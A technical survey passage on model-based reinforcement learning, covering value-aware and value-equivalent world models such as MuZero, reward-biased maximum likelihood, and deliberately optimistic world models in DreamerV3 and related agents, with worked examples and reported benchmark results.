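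Reweighting could not have helped the first group, because the errors on the sampled trips were all zero and remain zero under any weights. Aguilar Martín proves that no score based only on the model's outputs at sampled points can detect a flaw that lies entirely outside those points. Fixing such a flaw requires other information, such as prior knowledge that there is a wall or trips that follow the planner's own choices.

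### Details that a later task may need

The main objection to value-aware training is that it uses the current value function to determine what is relevant. When an agent's task is to get through a door, VaGraM may give the carpet's colour almost no weight. If the task then changes to following the red carpet, the agent may have a model that can't distinguish red from blue. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) notes that a model fitted narrowly to an agent's current experience is often acceptable for a single task, but the mismatch becomes critical when the environment changes.

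The same thing can happen within one task. If the critic's value estimates wrongly ignore a latch, the model may never learn what the latch does. Imagined experience then won't correct the error. Real experience can, but only if the agent happens to use the latch.

Training only on prediction doesn't guarantee a general model either. Lambert and colleagues trained cartpole models with the goal at the centre of the track, then asked the planner to reach other positions. The planner did well near the centre and worse farther away, where the training data were sparse. The task had narrowed the model by determining which data the agent collected, even though no reward gradient had shaped it.

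One response is to prepare the model for many value functions, as the 2017 method did. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) describes a related approach that uses the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. If this distance between the model's distribution and the true one is 0.1, the error in expected value is at most 0.2 for any value function that changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. This limits the error on tasks the designer hasn't thought of, but the model has to represent the carpet again, which uses up much of the capacity it had saved.

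Another response is to train on many tasks at once. Wei and colleagues describe an agent, TD-MPC, which trained on 80 tasks and then adapted to new ones. It performed almost twice as well as an agent trained from scratch. Its developers didn't check whether its model had become more accurate, and a different study of training on many tasks found models that were still "wrong yet useful".

A designer can also keep an ordinary prediction loss alongside the value-aware one. Adding 0.1 times the plain squared error to VaGraM's loss gives every detail a weight of at least 0.1. Errors in predicting the carpet then still add slightly to the loss, so the model keeps using some capacity to learn about it even while the critic's value estimates don't depend on it. The right minimum weight depends on how likely the task is to change, which can't be inferred from the current reward.

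## Value-equivalent models: MuZero and its relatives

Value-aware losses change how much each prediction error counts, but the model still predicts states. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019; a version appeared in *Nature* in 2020) introduced MuZero, a program that plays board games and Atari video games. MuZero's world model only has to predict rewards, values and the agent's own choice of action, not observations or real states. The value and action targets also derive from reward, so every training signal that shapes MuZero's latent states leaks reward into the world model.

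### How MuZero learns

MuZero's encoder turns recent observations into a latent state. Its dynamics model takes a latent state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next latent state. A prediction network outputs a policy and a value from each latent state.

MuZero chooses a move by searching through possible futures, as AlphaZero does. Each simulation follows promising actions through the dynamics model, adds a new latent state to the search tree, and uses that state's predicted value to update the value estimates of the actions that led to it. The search favors actions to which the policy assigns high probability. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games.

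AlphaZero searches with a simulator that implements the game's rules. MuZero is given the legal moves only for the current position. Deeper in the search tree, only what its networks have learned keeps it from considering illegal moves or continuing past the end of the game.

During training, MuZero encodes the start of a stored sequence and then feeds the actions it really took through the dynamics model for K = 5 steps. The loss is

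Σₖ [ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rₖ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vₖ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pₖ) ] + c‖θ‖²,

where k runs from 0 to K. The three terms in brackets compare the predicted reward r, value v and policy p with their targets u, z and π. The last term discourages large parameters.

| Prediction | Target | Parameters that the error changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | the reward the agent received | dynamics model, encoder |
| Value | rewards received over the next n steps, plus the search's estimate of the rest | prediction network, dynamics model, encoder |
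| Policy | the share of simulations the search gave to each action | prediction network, dynamics model, encoder |

In Atari games, n is 10. In board games, the value target is simply the final result, and there is no separate reward loss.

The gradient of the error at step k passes back through the prediction network, then through the dynamics model k times, and into the encoder. Schrittwieser and colleagues halve the gradient each time it passes back through the dynamics model, so the gradient from an error five steps ahead is scaled by 1/32 when it reaches the encoder. The encoder therefore learns mostly from errors about the near future.

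MuZero's search results enter the loss as fixed numbers, so no gradient passes through the search and MuZero has no reward-maximisation gradient. The search looks for high-value actions, and the networks learn to predict its results and the observed outcomes.

A toy model shows how weakly these losses constrain the latent state. Suppose the encoder outputs w, the dynamics model multiplies it by m, and the product is the predicted value one step ahead. If the target is 1, then w = 0.5 with m = 2 and w = 2 with m = 0.5 both fit perfectly. The full loss has more terms and rules out many such combinations, but no term compares a latent state with an observation. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that make planning most accurate.

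MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, without being given the rules. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041 per cent of a human tester's, compared with 1,921 per cent for the best earlier agent.

### When two models agree about value

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define what a model of this kind has to get right. Planning repeatedly applies the Bellman update, which estimates a state's value from the next reward and the value of the next state:

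(T_π v)(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ].

Here π is the policy that picks the action a, and v is any function that assigns a number to each state. Two models are value-equivalent for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if they give the same result for every π in Π and every v in V, even if they differ in every other way.

Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal chance, with no reward along the way and no discounting, but a model predicts that it always leads to a third state, C. If A is worth 2, B is worth 0 and C is worth 1, the model gives the action the right value even though the action never leads to C.

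| Values of A, B and C | True expected value | Model's value |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −2, 0, −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0, 6, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second row reverses every sign, and the two still agree, so the model isn't biased toward good outcomes. The last two rows represent new tasks. The model undervalues the action in one and overvalues it in the other, because its estimate is right only when C's value is midway between A's and B's.

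Adding policies and functions narrows the set of such models. With 10 states and 2 actions, a transition model has 180 free numbers, because each of the 20 state-action pairs has ten probabilities that sum to one. Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model must be right for m independent policies and k independent functions, at most 10 × (20 − mk) free numbers remain. The limit is 140 with two policies and three functions, and zero with two policies and ten functions, which leaves only the true model.

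"The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning" argues that because many different models can be value-equivalent, an agent with limited capacity should look for one it can represent. Even when a small model could be exactly value-equivalent, maximum likelihood may choose one that isn't. The experiments trained value-equivalent and maximum-likelihood models on data from random actions in a grid of four rooms, a ball-catching game and cartpole. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, particularly when capacity was tightest.

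### Correct values from impossible moves

A stricter-sounding condition turns out to allow more models. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, require only that each policy in Π has the same long-run value in the model as in the environment:

ṽ_π(s) = v_π(s) for every state s and every π in Π.

The definition no longer includes the functions in V, since each policy determines its own value function. The model can now get individual steps wrong as long as the errors cancel. In one grid world, a model that satisfied the definition for every policy often predicted diagonal moves, which the real grid didn't allow.

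Such a model is still safe to plan with. Grimm and colleagues prove that if the condition holds for all deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in a given state, then the best policy in the model is also the best in the environment. Leaving out a single policy can break this guarantee, because if that policy is the only best one, the model may undervalue it and the planner will then choose another.

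Under some simplifying assumptions, Grimm and colleagues prove that lowering MuZero's loss lowers an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence, but only for the policy currently collecting the data. To cover more policies, they stored earlier versions of the policy with their value functions and trained the model on those as well. This slightly improved the median score across the 57 Atari games.

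### What MuZero's model learns in practice

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how far a trained model can be trusted beyond its own policy. It trained 30 agents on cartpole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. It compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the real environment gave.

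The models predicted a step or two ahead almost perfectly for the policy that had collected their data. Their errors grew as they predicted further ahead, even within the 5 or 10 steps over which they had trained. By this measure, the models weren't value-equivalent even for that policy.

To test the models on other behaviour, He and colleagues ran every possible sequence of 8 actions in cartpole and 4 in the other two games, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the model's error. In cartpole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also inaccurate at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. This matters because a planner can't find a better policy if the model doesn't predict that it is better.

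He and colleagues then removed the two parts of the search that compensate for a poor model. They replaced the policy's suggestions with equal probabilities for all actions, and the value network with random play inside the model. This search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked to some extent in cartpole, though much less well than the same search with the true dynamics. When they restored the policy's suggestions, planning did modestly better than the policy alone in cartpole and Lunar Lander, but no better in Breakout.

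The policy's suggestions helped partly by keeping the search in situations familiar to the model. In cartpole, sequences explored with these suggestions had smaller value errors than those explored without them. The policy therefore protects MuZero from model exploitation somewhat as an uncertainty penalty would, although nobody designed it for that purpose.

MuZero's performance at Go seems to be evidence against this. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it with searches of about 0.1 seconds and found that its learned model performed as well as AlphaZero's perfect simulator in searches of up to 10 seconds. But the policy and value networks guided those searches, so they tested the model mainly on moves that a strong player would consider. In Atari games, the benefit of longer searches levelled off at about 100 simulations. Jinke He and colleagues suspect that much of MuZero's success comes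 from the model's effect on how the networks represent value and policy, and less from its usefulness as a simulator. They tested only MuZero's original losses, on three small problems, so this remains a conjecture for Go.

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, looked at the latent states directly. They used MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and gave MuZero a latent state of four numbers. Value had strongly warped the latent space compared with the car's real positions and speeds. They also followed one drive in two ways, encoding every observation or encoding only the first and letting the dynamics model predict the rest. The two paths should have described the same drive with the same total reward, but they drifted apart in the latent space. Dreamer's dynamics loss directly penalises a gap of this kind,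 whereas MuZero's loss penalises it only if it changes a predicted reward, value or policy.

### Why matching sampled values rewards false certainty

So far, the model that always predicts C has merely been allowed. But the value-aware loss that compares one random outcome from the model with the actual outcome, which made the door forecasts overconfident, actively favours it over the truth. If the two outcomes are independent draws, the average loss is

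(model's mean value − true mean value)² + variance under the model + variance under the truth.

With A, B and C worth 2, 0 and 1, the result is as follows.

| Model | Gap in means, squared | Model variance | True variance | Loss | Loss minus model variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B with equal chance (true) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Always C (false) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The false model scores better because it is deterministic. The correction by Voelcker and colleagues subtracts the model's variance, so the two models score the same, as they should under a loss that measures only value.

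MuZero's dynamics model is deterministic, so it has no variance to shrink. It predicts one latent state for each action, even when the outcome depends on chance. Its values can still be correct, because the latent state can represent "A or B, with equal chance" rather than a single outcome. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under mild continuity conditions, a deterministic latent model can predict the correct expected value one step ahead in a random environment.

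A random model causes a second problem if the same loss also trains the value function. Even a perfect model can sample A when the real episode goes to B, and the loss then compares the value of A with the return from B. Over many episodes, this pulls the values of A and B toward their average of 1, so the agent can no longer tell the good outcome from the bad one. Subtracting the variance corrects the average value but doesn't guarantee that each state's value is correct. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend training the model with the corrected loss and the value function with a standard loss on states the agent actually reached.

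Their experiments support the correction mainly where the theory predicts a benefit. On 1,000 small, randomly generated environments, the correction made no difference when outcomes were nearly certain, but it improved value estimates as outcomes became more random. When they trained agents to control simulated bodies, the correction clearly helped on a humanoid if a MuZero-style loss trained both the model and the value function, but it had less effect on a dog. Stochastic models did better than deterministic ones on the dog even though the simulator has no randomness, perhaps because they make it harder for the value function to exploit the model's errors.

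### Adding predictions that don't depend on reward

If rewards are rare, MuZero's losses give the encoder little to learn from at first. Several successors therefore add a loss that compares the latent state the dynamics model predicted with the one the encoder produces when the real observation arrives:

‖ f(φ(x), a) − sg(φ(x′)) ‖².

Here φ is the encoder and f is the dynamics model. The loss contains no reward, so the model can learn how the world changes before the agent has found any reward. *MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) attributes the improved data efficiency of EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero, to an added objective for learning representations. TD-MPC2, which uses a value loss like MuZero's for continuous control, also predicts its own latent states. In Voelcker and colleagues' humanoid tests, agents learned little without the added loss.

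The added loss can conflict with value prediction. Suppose a door is open half the time, the encoder represents shut as 0 and open as 1, and the critic assigns latent state z the value z². The best single prediction of the latent state is the average, 0.5, which has a value of 0.25, but the true expected value is 0.5. The two losses agree in general only if value changes linearly with the latent state.

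MuDreamer replaces image reconstruction in DreamerV3 with other predictions. It trains its latent states by predicting reward, value, whether the episode continues, and the action the agent just took. The network that predicts the action takes the previous latent state and the new observation's features as input, so it has to detect what the action changed. Predicting the action provides a learning signal even when there is no reward. A decoder still reconstructs the images, but a stop-gradient prevents its errors from affecting the latent states.

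DreamerV2 barely learned when Hafner and colleagues blocked its image gradients, so the new losses have to replace much of the training signal that those gradients provided. They also need protection against collapse, and Burchi and Timofte found that batch normalisation, which rescales each feature using its average and spread across a batch of examples, was enough.

Burchi and Timofte tested MuDreamer on control tasks with unrelated videos playing in the background. MuDreamer learned to separate the relevant details from the videos, while DreamerV3 mostly modeled the background. On an Atari benchmark with little training data, the two performed about equally well. Burchi and Timofte also used the isolated decoder to draw MuDreamer's predictions for the 59 steps after it had seen five images, and the pictures were accurate. A latent state can therefore contain much of an image's content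 without any gradient from reconstruction.

The value loss that shapes MuDreamer's latent states uses stored rewards and a slowly updated copy of the value predictor, while a separate critic learns from imagined returns. This separation avoids one weakness of DreamerV3, whose value targets on stored experience include returns that the world model imagined.

### Recovering a world model from value estimates

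The model that always predicts C failed when the task changed. Fewer such models are possible when an agent learns several tasks at once, because the same prediction has to give the right value for all of them. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) use this constraint in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* to extract a world model from agents that learn only Q-values for a set of goals. A Q-value is the return an agent expects after taking a given action in a given state.

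Suppose an agent's Q-value for the action that leads to A or B is 1 when the states are worth 2, 0 and 1. Writing a, b and c for the probabilities of the three states, we have

2a + c = 1 and a + b + c = 1.

These equations allow any c between 0 and 1, with the rest split equally between a and b, so both the truth and "always C" fit. A second goal, for which the states are worth 0, 6 and 1 and the Q-value is 3, adds the equation 6b + c = 3. The only solution is then a = b = 0.5 and c = 0, which is the truth.

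Letcher and colleagues' method, P-learning, starts with a guess at the world model and adjusts that guess until it reproduces the agent's Q-values. If the goals don't determine a unique world model, the result depends on the initial guess. With only the first goal, a guess of "always C" would already reproduce the Q-values, so P-learning would never change it.

They prove that in a finite environment without randomness, one goal is typically enough. If outcomes are random, it is enough for the goals' reward functions to span the state space, which takes at least as many goals as states. In practice, they often needed far fewer. In three versions of the four-room grid, one goal was enough when moves were certain, four when wind could push the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could teleport.

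They also trained an agent to move a simulated jointed arm to four positions. These four tasks constrained the agent's Q-values enough that an accurate model of how the arm moves could be recovered from them, even for variables that the rewards never measured directly. Policies trained entirely inside that model were close to optimal at reaching particular speeds, although the agent had only practised reaching positions.

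This weakens the objection that learning from reward must leave an agent with a narrow view of the world, at least if the agent learns from varied rewards. But the recovered model is only as good as the Q-values, so exaggerated values can lead to false predictions about events. If the agent had overestimated the second Q-value at 3.5, the equations would give c = −0.25, which isn't a probability, and the closest valid model would still be wrong about the value.

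### Whether these models think wishfully

MuZero's reward loss gives a reward-prediction gradient, which lowers forecasts that are too high. None of its losses includes a bonus like the one that held the belief about the door at 0.707.

The value targets are less reliable, because in Atari games they include the search's estimate of what happens after ten steps. The search runs more simulations for actions that look good, so its estimate can be too high for the same reason that the prediction for the best-looking of ten plans can be. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists value overestimation among the practical problems of deep reinforcement learning.

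Such errors can build up. Suppose every search adds an excess of b to the value network's estimate. The network learns from the inflated target, and the next search adds b to the inflated network. If e is the error at which this process settles, then

e = γ¹⁰(e + b).

With MuZero's γ of 0.997, the eventual error e is about 33 times the excess b added per search, so an excess of 0.1 would grow into an error of 3.3. Training on this inflated value would also affect the encoder and dynamics model. Reversing the sign of every reward wouldn't turn the excess into a deficit, because the search would still favour the actions with the highest estimated values.

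The calculation assumes that b never shrinks. In practice, the agent is likely to try an action it overrates, and the rewards that follow then enter the targets. The bias should last longest where the agent can't act on its estimates, such as when it learns from a fixed set of recordings. In board games, MuZero avoids the problem because the value target is the result of the game. MuZero Reanalyze, a variant that re-examines old games with newer networks, takes its value estimate from a recent copy of the value network instead of from the search. This removes the search's direct contribution to the excess, though the copy can have its own errors.

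He et al. measured the size of each of MuZero's prediction errors but not the direction, so their results don't show how optimistic it is. Comparing predicted and actual returns for random and chosen plans would show the direction. Finding out whether the agent falsely believes that a particular door is open would be harder, because MuZero's latent states have no fixed meaning. A designer would have to train a separate network to read from the latent state whether the door is open, with a stop-gradient in between, as Burchi and Timofte did with their image decoder.

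## World models made optimistic on purpose

MuZero has no loss that favours higher reward predictions. A few designs deliberately add one, because an agent that fits its model only to its own experience may never try a good action that the model underrates. These designs are also the most direct test of what happens when reward maximisation leaks into the model's training.

### How a well-fitted model can keep an agent on the worse route

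Suppose the door is now open 80 per cent of the time, making it a better choice than the corridor, which always gives 0.6. The agent sets q to the share of its visits that found the door open, and uses the door only while q is above 0.6. If the door is shut on the first visit, q is 0, so the agent switches to the corridor and learns nothing more about the door. If the door is open on the first visit and shut on the second, q is 0.5 and the agent also switches. Across all possible sequences of visits, the agent has about a 46 per cent chance of abandoning the door for good, after which it earns 0.6 per trip instead of an average of 0.8.

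The opposite mistake tends to correct itself, because an agent keeps using a door that it overrates.

*Adaptive control of Markov chains. I. Finite parameter set* (Borkar and Varaiya, 1979) studies an agent with a finite list of candidate models. The agent always adopts the model that makes its data most likely and follows the policy assigned to that model. It eventually settles on one model, which need not be the true one. That model correctly predicts the results of the actions the agent still takes, but it can be wrong about all the others. Control theorists call learning a model this way closed-loop identification, because the current model determines which actions generate the data.

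*Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (Mete, Singh and colleagues, 2020) explains why the error runs in one direction. The model correctly predicts the reward from the policy the agent has settled on. It also predicts that no other policy would do better, though one might. The highest reward possible under the model is therefore no higher than the highest reward actually possible. In the example, the model's maximum is 0.6 and the true maximum is 0.8.

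The mathematician Petr Mandl showed in 1974 that the problem disappears if any two candidate models make different predictions for every action in every state, because every action then helps to reveal the true model. The door example doesn't meet this condition, because a walk down the corridor looks the same however often the door is open.

### Kumar and Becker's opposite bias

Kumar and Becker (1982), in *A new family of optimal adaptive controllers for Markov chains*, proposed a remedy, reward-biased maximum likelihood. After t observations, the agent picks the model that maximises

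a(t) × (best average reward possible under the model) + (1/t) × (log-likelihood of the data),

and follows the best policy for that model. The weight a(t) must shrink to zero as t grows, while t × a(t) must grow without limit.

Multiplying the formula by t shows what these conditions do. The score becomes the full log-likelihood plus B times the best average reward under the model, where B = t × a(t). Suppose the agent has visited the door once and found it shut. The log-likelihood is log(1 − q), and the best average reward is 0.6 or q, whichever is larger. Until B reaches about 7.6, the best-scoring model has q = 0. At that point, its q jumps to 0.87, and the agent tries the door again.

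If a(t) is 1/√t, then B is √t and the agent returns after about 57 steps. If B grows only as log t, it returns after about 1,900 steps. If B stops growing at 5, the agent never returns, which is why the total bonus has to grow without limit.

A second failure doubles the threshold, so with B = √t the agent makes its third visit at about step 228. A door that never opened would get about 14 visits in the first 10,000 steps.

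The other condition, that a(t) shrinks to zero, keeps the model accurate about actions the agent continues to test. A constant bonus per observation would leave a permanent error, like the belief of 0.707 that the door would be open, when it was open half the time.

Kumar and Becker proved that their controller's long-run average performance equals that of a controller that knows the true probabilities. But a finite loss doesn't change an average over infinite time, so later researchers measure regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the best policy from the start. An agent stuck in the corridor loses 0.2 per trip, so its regret grows in proportion to time. In 2020, Mete and colleagues proved that a version of reward-biased maximum likelihood keeps regret to a multiple of log t. In their simulations, it also beat two standard exploration methods.

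This proof assumes knowledge that a real agent often lacks. The size of the bonus depends on the smallest non-zero transition probability and on the gap between the best and second-best policies. The agent must also know in advance which transitions are impossible. Otherwise, the bonus can lead the model to assign probability to an impossible outcome, such as the imaginary treasure behind the door.

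In *Maximize to Explore*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023) extend the idea to more general kinds of model. They choose the weight before learning begins and keep it fixed, so the agent has to maximise only one objective. They prove that, under some structural assumptions, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. Their practical versions beat the agents they were built on in simulated robot tasks with rare rewards.

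### A reward-maximisation gradient in DreamerV3

In *Optimistic World Models*, Mete and colleagues argue that Dreamer-style agents can fall into the same trap, because they fit a model to their own experience and then train a policy on it as if it were true. They considered upper confidence bounds, a better-known form of optimism in which the agent acts on the most favourable model consistent with the data. This requires uncertainty estimates and constrained optimisation, which are difficult with large neural networks. Reward bias requires only an extra loss, so they added one to DreamerV3 and to STORM, a similar agent that uses a transformer.

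For each imagined sequence, the loss is

−α Σ A × log p(next latent state) − η Σ H(p).

Here p is the dynamics model's forecast. The advantage A is the imagined return minus the critic's estimate, divided by the typical spread of returns if that spread exceeds 1. H is entropy, which measures how spread out the forecast is. The second term discourages forecasts concentrated on a few lucky outcomes. The constants α and η set the strength of each term.

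The loss has the same form as DreamerV3's policy loss, but uses the probability of the next latent state instead of the probability of an action. If an imagined transition leads to a higher return than the critic's estimate, training makes the model predict that transition more often. Dividing by the spread of returns keeps large rewards from automatically increasing the bias.

In the door example, suppose the critic correctly reports the model's expectation, q. An imagined open door then has an advantage of 1 − q, and a shut door has an advantage of −q. The slopes of their log probabilities are 1/q and −1/(1 − q). Weighting each product by how often the model imagines that outcome gives an average slope of

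q × (1 − q)/q + (1 − q) × q/(1 − q) = 1.

Without the entropy term, the loss is therefore equivalent to the earlier bonus of kq, with k = α. If the door is open half the time, an α of 0.0001 moves the belief from 0.5 to 0.500025, and an α of 0.1 moves it to 0.525.

The bias in DreamerV3 could be larger than this, because its dynamics loss switches off when the forecast is within 1 nat of the encoder's state. If the door is the only uncertain thing, and the encoder gives "open" a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 after seeing it, the forecast could rise from 0.5 to 0.75 before the dynamics loss switched back on. Over many updates, even a small optimistic gradient might push the forecast that far.

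### What the optimistic agents gained

Mete and colleagues tested the optimistic DreamerV3 on 26 Atari games with about two hours of play per game. They scored each game on a scale where random play is 0 per cent and a human tester is 100 per cent. Over ten runs of each game, the optimistic version had a mean score of 152.68 per cent, compared with 97.45 per cent for the original DreamerV3.

Two games account for almost all the gain. The table shows each game's contribution, in percentage points, to the change in the 26-game average. It also shows the same calculation with interquartile means, which exclude the highest and lowest quarters of the runs before averaging.

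| Games | Change using means | Change using interquartile means |
|---|---|---|
| Krull | +30.6 | −5.5 |
| Up N Down | +23.0 | +19.1 |
| The other 24 | +1.6 | +1.7 |
| All 26 | +55.2 | +15.3 |

In Krull, the mean score doubled from 8,320 to 16,816, but the interquartile mean fell from 8,737 to 7,213. A few exceptional runs must have raised the mean while the typical run got worse. The improvement in Up N Down is more convincing, since its interquartile mean rose from 14,107 to 69,470. The optimistic agent's mean score was higher in 14 games, lower in 11 and tied in one. The median game's score stayed at about 22.9 per cent.

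The method is meant to help when rewards are rare, but the 26-game average barely measures that. In Private Eye, a game with rare rewards, the interquartile mean rose from 147 to 1,298. A human scores 69,571, so this improvement adds less than a tenth of a point to the average. In another task with rare rewards, swinging up a two-link pendulum, the mean score rose from 8.4 to 34.6 out of 1,000. The score on the equivalent cartpole task rose from 664 to 747. Most of the other control tasks changed little.

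The optimistic version of STORM gained less, averaging 80.68 per cent against the original's 75.90, and it did worse in 12 of the 26 games.

All the main tests used an α of 0.0001. On the sparse cartpole task, the agent performed poorly with an α of 0.1 and learned nothing with an η of 0.03. Kumar and Becker's guarantee doesn't cover these agents, because it requires the bias to shrink to zero and a constant α doesn't meet that condition. Mete and colleagues tried several schedules for reducing α and suggest that an adaptive one would work better.

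They did not report how accurate the optimistic model's predictions were. The scores show that an agent can perform well with a very small leak, and that the leak can help it find rare rewards, but they don't show how far the agent's beliefs moved. One way to measure this would be to train a second world model on the same recordings without the optimistic loss, then compare both models' predictions with what happened.

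### One objective for the model and the policy

*Mismatched No More* deliberately produces an optimistic model too, but its theory includes a correction. As in the earlier example, the ideal model raises the chance of an open door from one-half to two-thirds when the returns are 2 for open and 1 for shut. The policy's reward then includes log(p/q), where p is the true probability of a transition and q is the model's. Leaving out the discount factors, both outcomes now score the same:

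- open: log 2 + log(0.5/0.667) = 0.405
- shut: log 1 + log(0.5/0.333) = 0.405

This is the logarithm of 1.5, the true average return. The agent doesn't know p, so Eysenbach and colleagues estimate p/q from the output of a classifier trained to distinguish real transitions from the model's. Errors in the classifier therefore cause errors in the correction.

Eysenbach and colleagues tested the idea in a 10-by-10 grid where half of the agent's moves went in a random direction. In the optimistic model, these random moves tended to go toward the goal. An agent trained with this model learned faster than one trained with the true dynamics, although both faced the true dynamics when tested. However, the researchers computed the optimistic model from the true dynamics, so the experiment shows that optimism can speed up learning once the agent has such a model, but not that the agent could have learned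 the model.

In another grid, the model had to treat each block of nine squares alike, so it predicted that the agent could sometimes walk through walls. With the correction, the policy avoided the squares where the model was wrong and reached the goal, but without it, the policy tried to go through a wall and failed.

On more complex robot tasks, the correction made performance worse because it penalises the policy for visiting states where the model is inaccurate, and an exploring agent has most to learn there. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore dropped the correction from the policy's reward and kept the optimistic model. This version isn't guaranteed to avoid overestimating the return. It roughly matched MBPO, an agent whose model is trained by maximum likelihood, on three locomotion tasks and beat it on four manipulation tasks. The comparison doesn't show how much optimism helped, since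 the new model was also trained to fool a classifier, which may have made it more accurate.

The model's predictions were optimistic. In a task where a robot arm pushes a puck, the model predicted that the puck would move toward the gripper before the arm touched it. In half-cheetah, the model made the robot more likely to stay upright after tripping.

Unlike Mete and colleagues, Eysenbach and colleagues measured prediction error. On one manipulation task, their model's error was close to that of a likelihood-trained model. On a drawer-opening task, it was much lower in three of five runs, but the other two didn't seem to converge. Squared error doesn't depend on the direction of an error, so these measurements don't show how much of the error was toward higher reward.

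They also moved the goal in the first grid to see whether the optimistic model would harm learning on new tasks. The model made little difference for two of the new goals. For a third, difficult goal, the agent succeeded only with the optimistic model. That goal lay beyond the same wall as the original, so a bias toward getting around the wall was still useful.

### Expecting luck after assuming success

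A model can also become optimistic because of the way the designer asks for a plan. In control as inference, the designer treats success as an observed event and asks which actions probably led to it. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) explains how this works and where it goes wrong.

The method multiplies the probability of each sequence of events by e^(total reward), then rescales the results to sum to one. For a door that is open half the time, with rewards of 1 and 0, the belief that it is open becomes

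0.5e / (0.5e + 0.5) = 0.731.

The probability that the door was open, given that the trip succeeded, is 0.731. But the agent needs the probability that the door will be open if it goes there. Using 0.731 as that second probability assumes that choosing the door also makes it more likely to be open.

The same error affects how the agent values actions. It computes log E[e^V], where E is the average over possible outcomes and V is an outcome's value, instead of simply averaging the values. For the door, this gives 0.62, which is higher than the corridor's 0.6, so the agent prefers the worse route.

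With larger rewards, the error can be enormous. A gamble with a 1 per cent chance of winning 10 and a 99 per cent chance of losing 10 has a true average of −9.8, but this formula gives it a value of about 5.4. As Levine notes, one excellent outcome can dominate the estimate even if terrible outcomes are much more likely.

The repair, formally called structured variational inference, holds the dynamics fixed and lets the assumption of success change only the policy. The agent then weights outcomes by their true probabilities, which values the door at 0.5 and the corridor at 0.6. Dreamer follows the same rule when it trains its policy without updating the world model. Exact inference and structured variational inference agree if every action has only one possible outcome, because the agent then cannot assume a lucky one. Rawat describes the optimism as an artifact of exact inference that structured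 variational inference removes.

For small rewards, log E[e^V] is close to the average of V plus half its variance, so maximising it favours risky actions. For the door, this approximation gives 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. Eysenbach and colleagues showed this problem in VMBPO, which uses this kind of exponential objective. In their test, one state gave slightly more reward than another, but wind blew the agent out of it half the time. VMBPO chose the windy state and got less reward on average, while their own method chose the calm one.

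An agent can make this mistake without a world model. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) studied agents that learn from recordings which actions preceded each return, then imitate the actions that preceded a high one. In the paper's gambling task, one action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses enough otherwise to average −2.5. If the recordings contain each action equally often, a third of those that earned 1 come from the gamble. An agent that imitates the recordings that earned 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it has.

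In the experiment, such an agent scored −0.02, compared with 1.0 for a standard value-based method. Paster and colleagues fixed the problem by sorting recordings into groups that depend on what the agent did but not on how lucky it was. When the agent instead asked for a high average return for the group, it also scored 1.0.

They point out that common benchmarks, such as Atari games and simulated locomotion, don't reveal the fault because chance plays little part in them. This also limits what the tests of *Optimistic World Models* can show, since a model that expects too much luck does little harm in a game where luck hardly matters.

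### When optimism helps and when it harms

Optimism is useful when the agent loses little by testing a belief and can act on what it learns. Suppose an untested door is either always open or always shut, and the agent will make 1,000 more trips after testing it. If the door is shut, the agent loses the 0.6 reward it would have earned by taking the corridor on that trip. If it is open, the agent gains 0.4 on each later trip, or 400 in total. The test is worthwhile if the chance that the door is open exceeds about 0.15 per cent, so even an agent that badly overestimates this chance would usually make the right decision.

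Now suppose that trying a shut door also triggers a trap that ends all future reward. A failed test then loses the agent about 600 in reward instead of 0.6, so the agent should try the door only if the chance that it is open exceeds 60 per cent. An optimistic model that raises the agent's belief that the door is open from 0.5 to 0.707 would make it try the door when it shouldn't. Finding out that the door is shut would not help the agent, because it could earn no more reward.

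The theory of reward-biased maximum likelihood assumes there are no such traps. The 2020 proof by Mete and colleagues requires that, under every policy, the agent can get from any state to any other in a finite average time, which isn't true of an agent that can break its own arm. *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2020) reports that Kumar and Becker's analysis also used a similar assumption, irreducibility.

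Optimism is also dangerous when the agent can't collect new data. An agent that trains only on recordings, as Dreamer 4 did, can't try an overrated door during training and find it shut. Deliberate optimism would make model exploitation worse by adding errors that look rewarding. Eysenbach and colleagues note that earlier work found penalties like their correction critical for learning from fixed recordings, although the correction hurt their own agents, which could explore.

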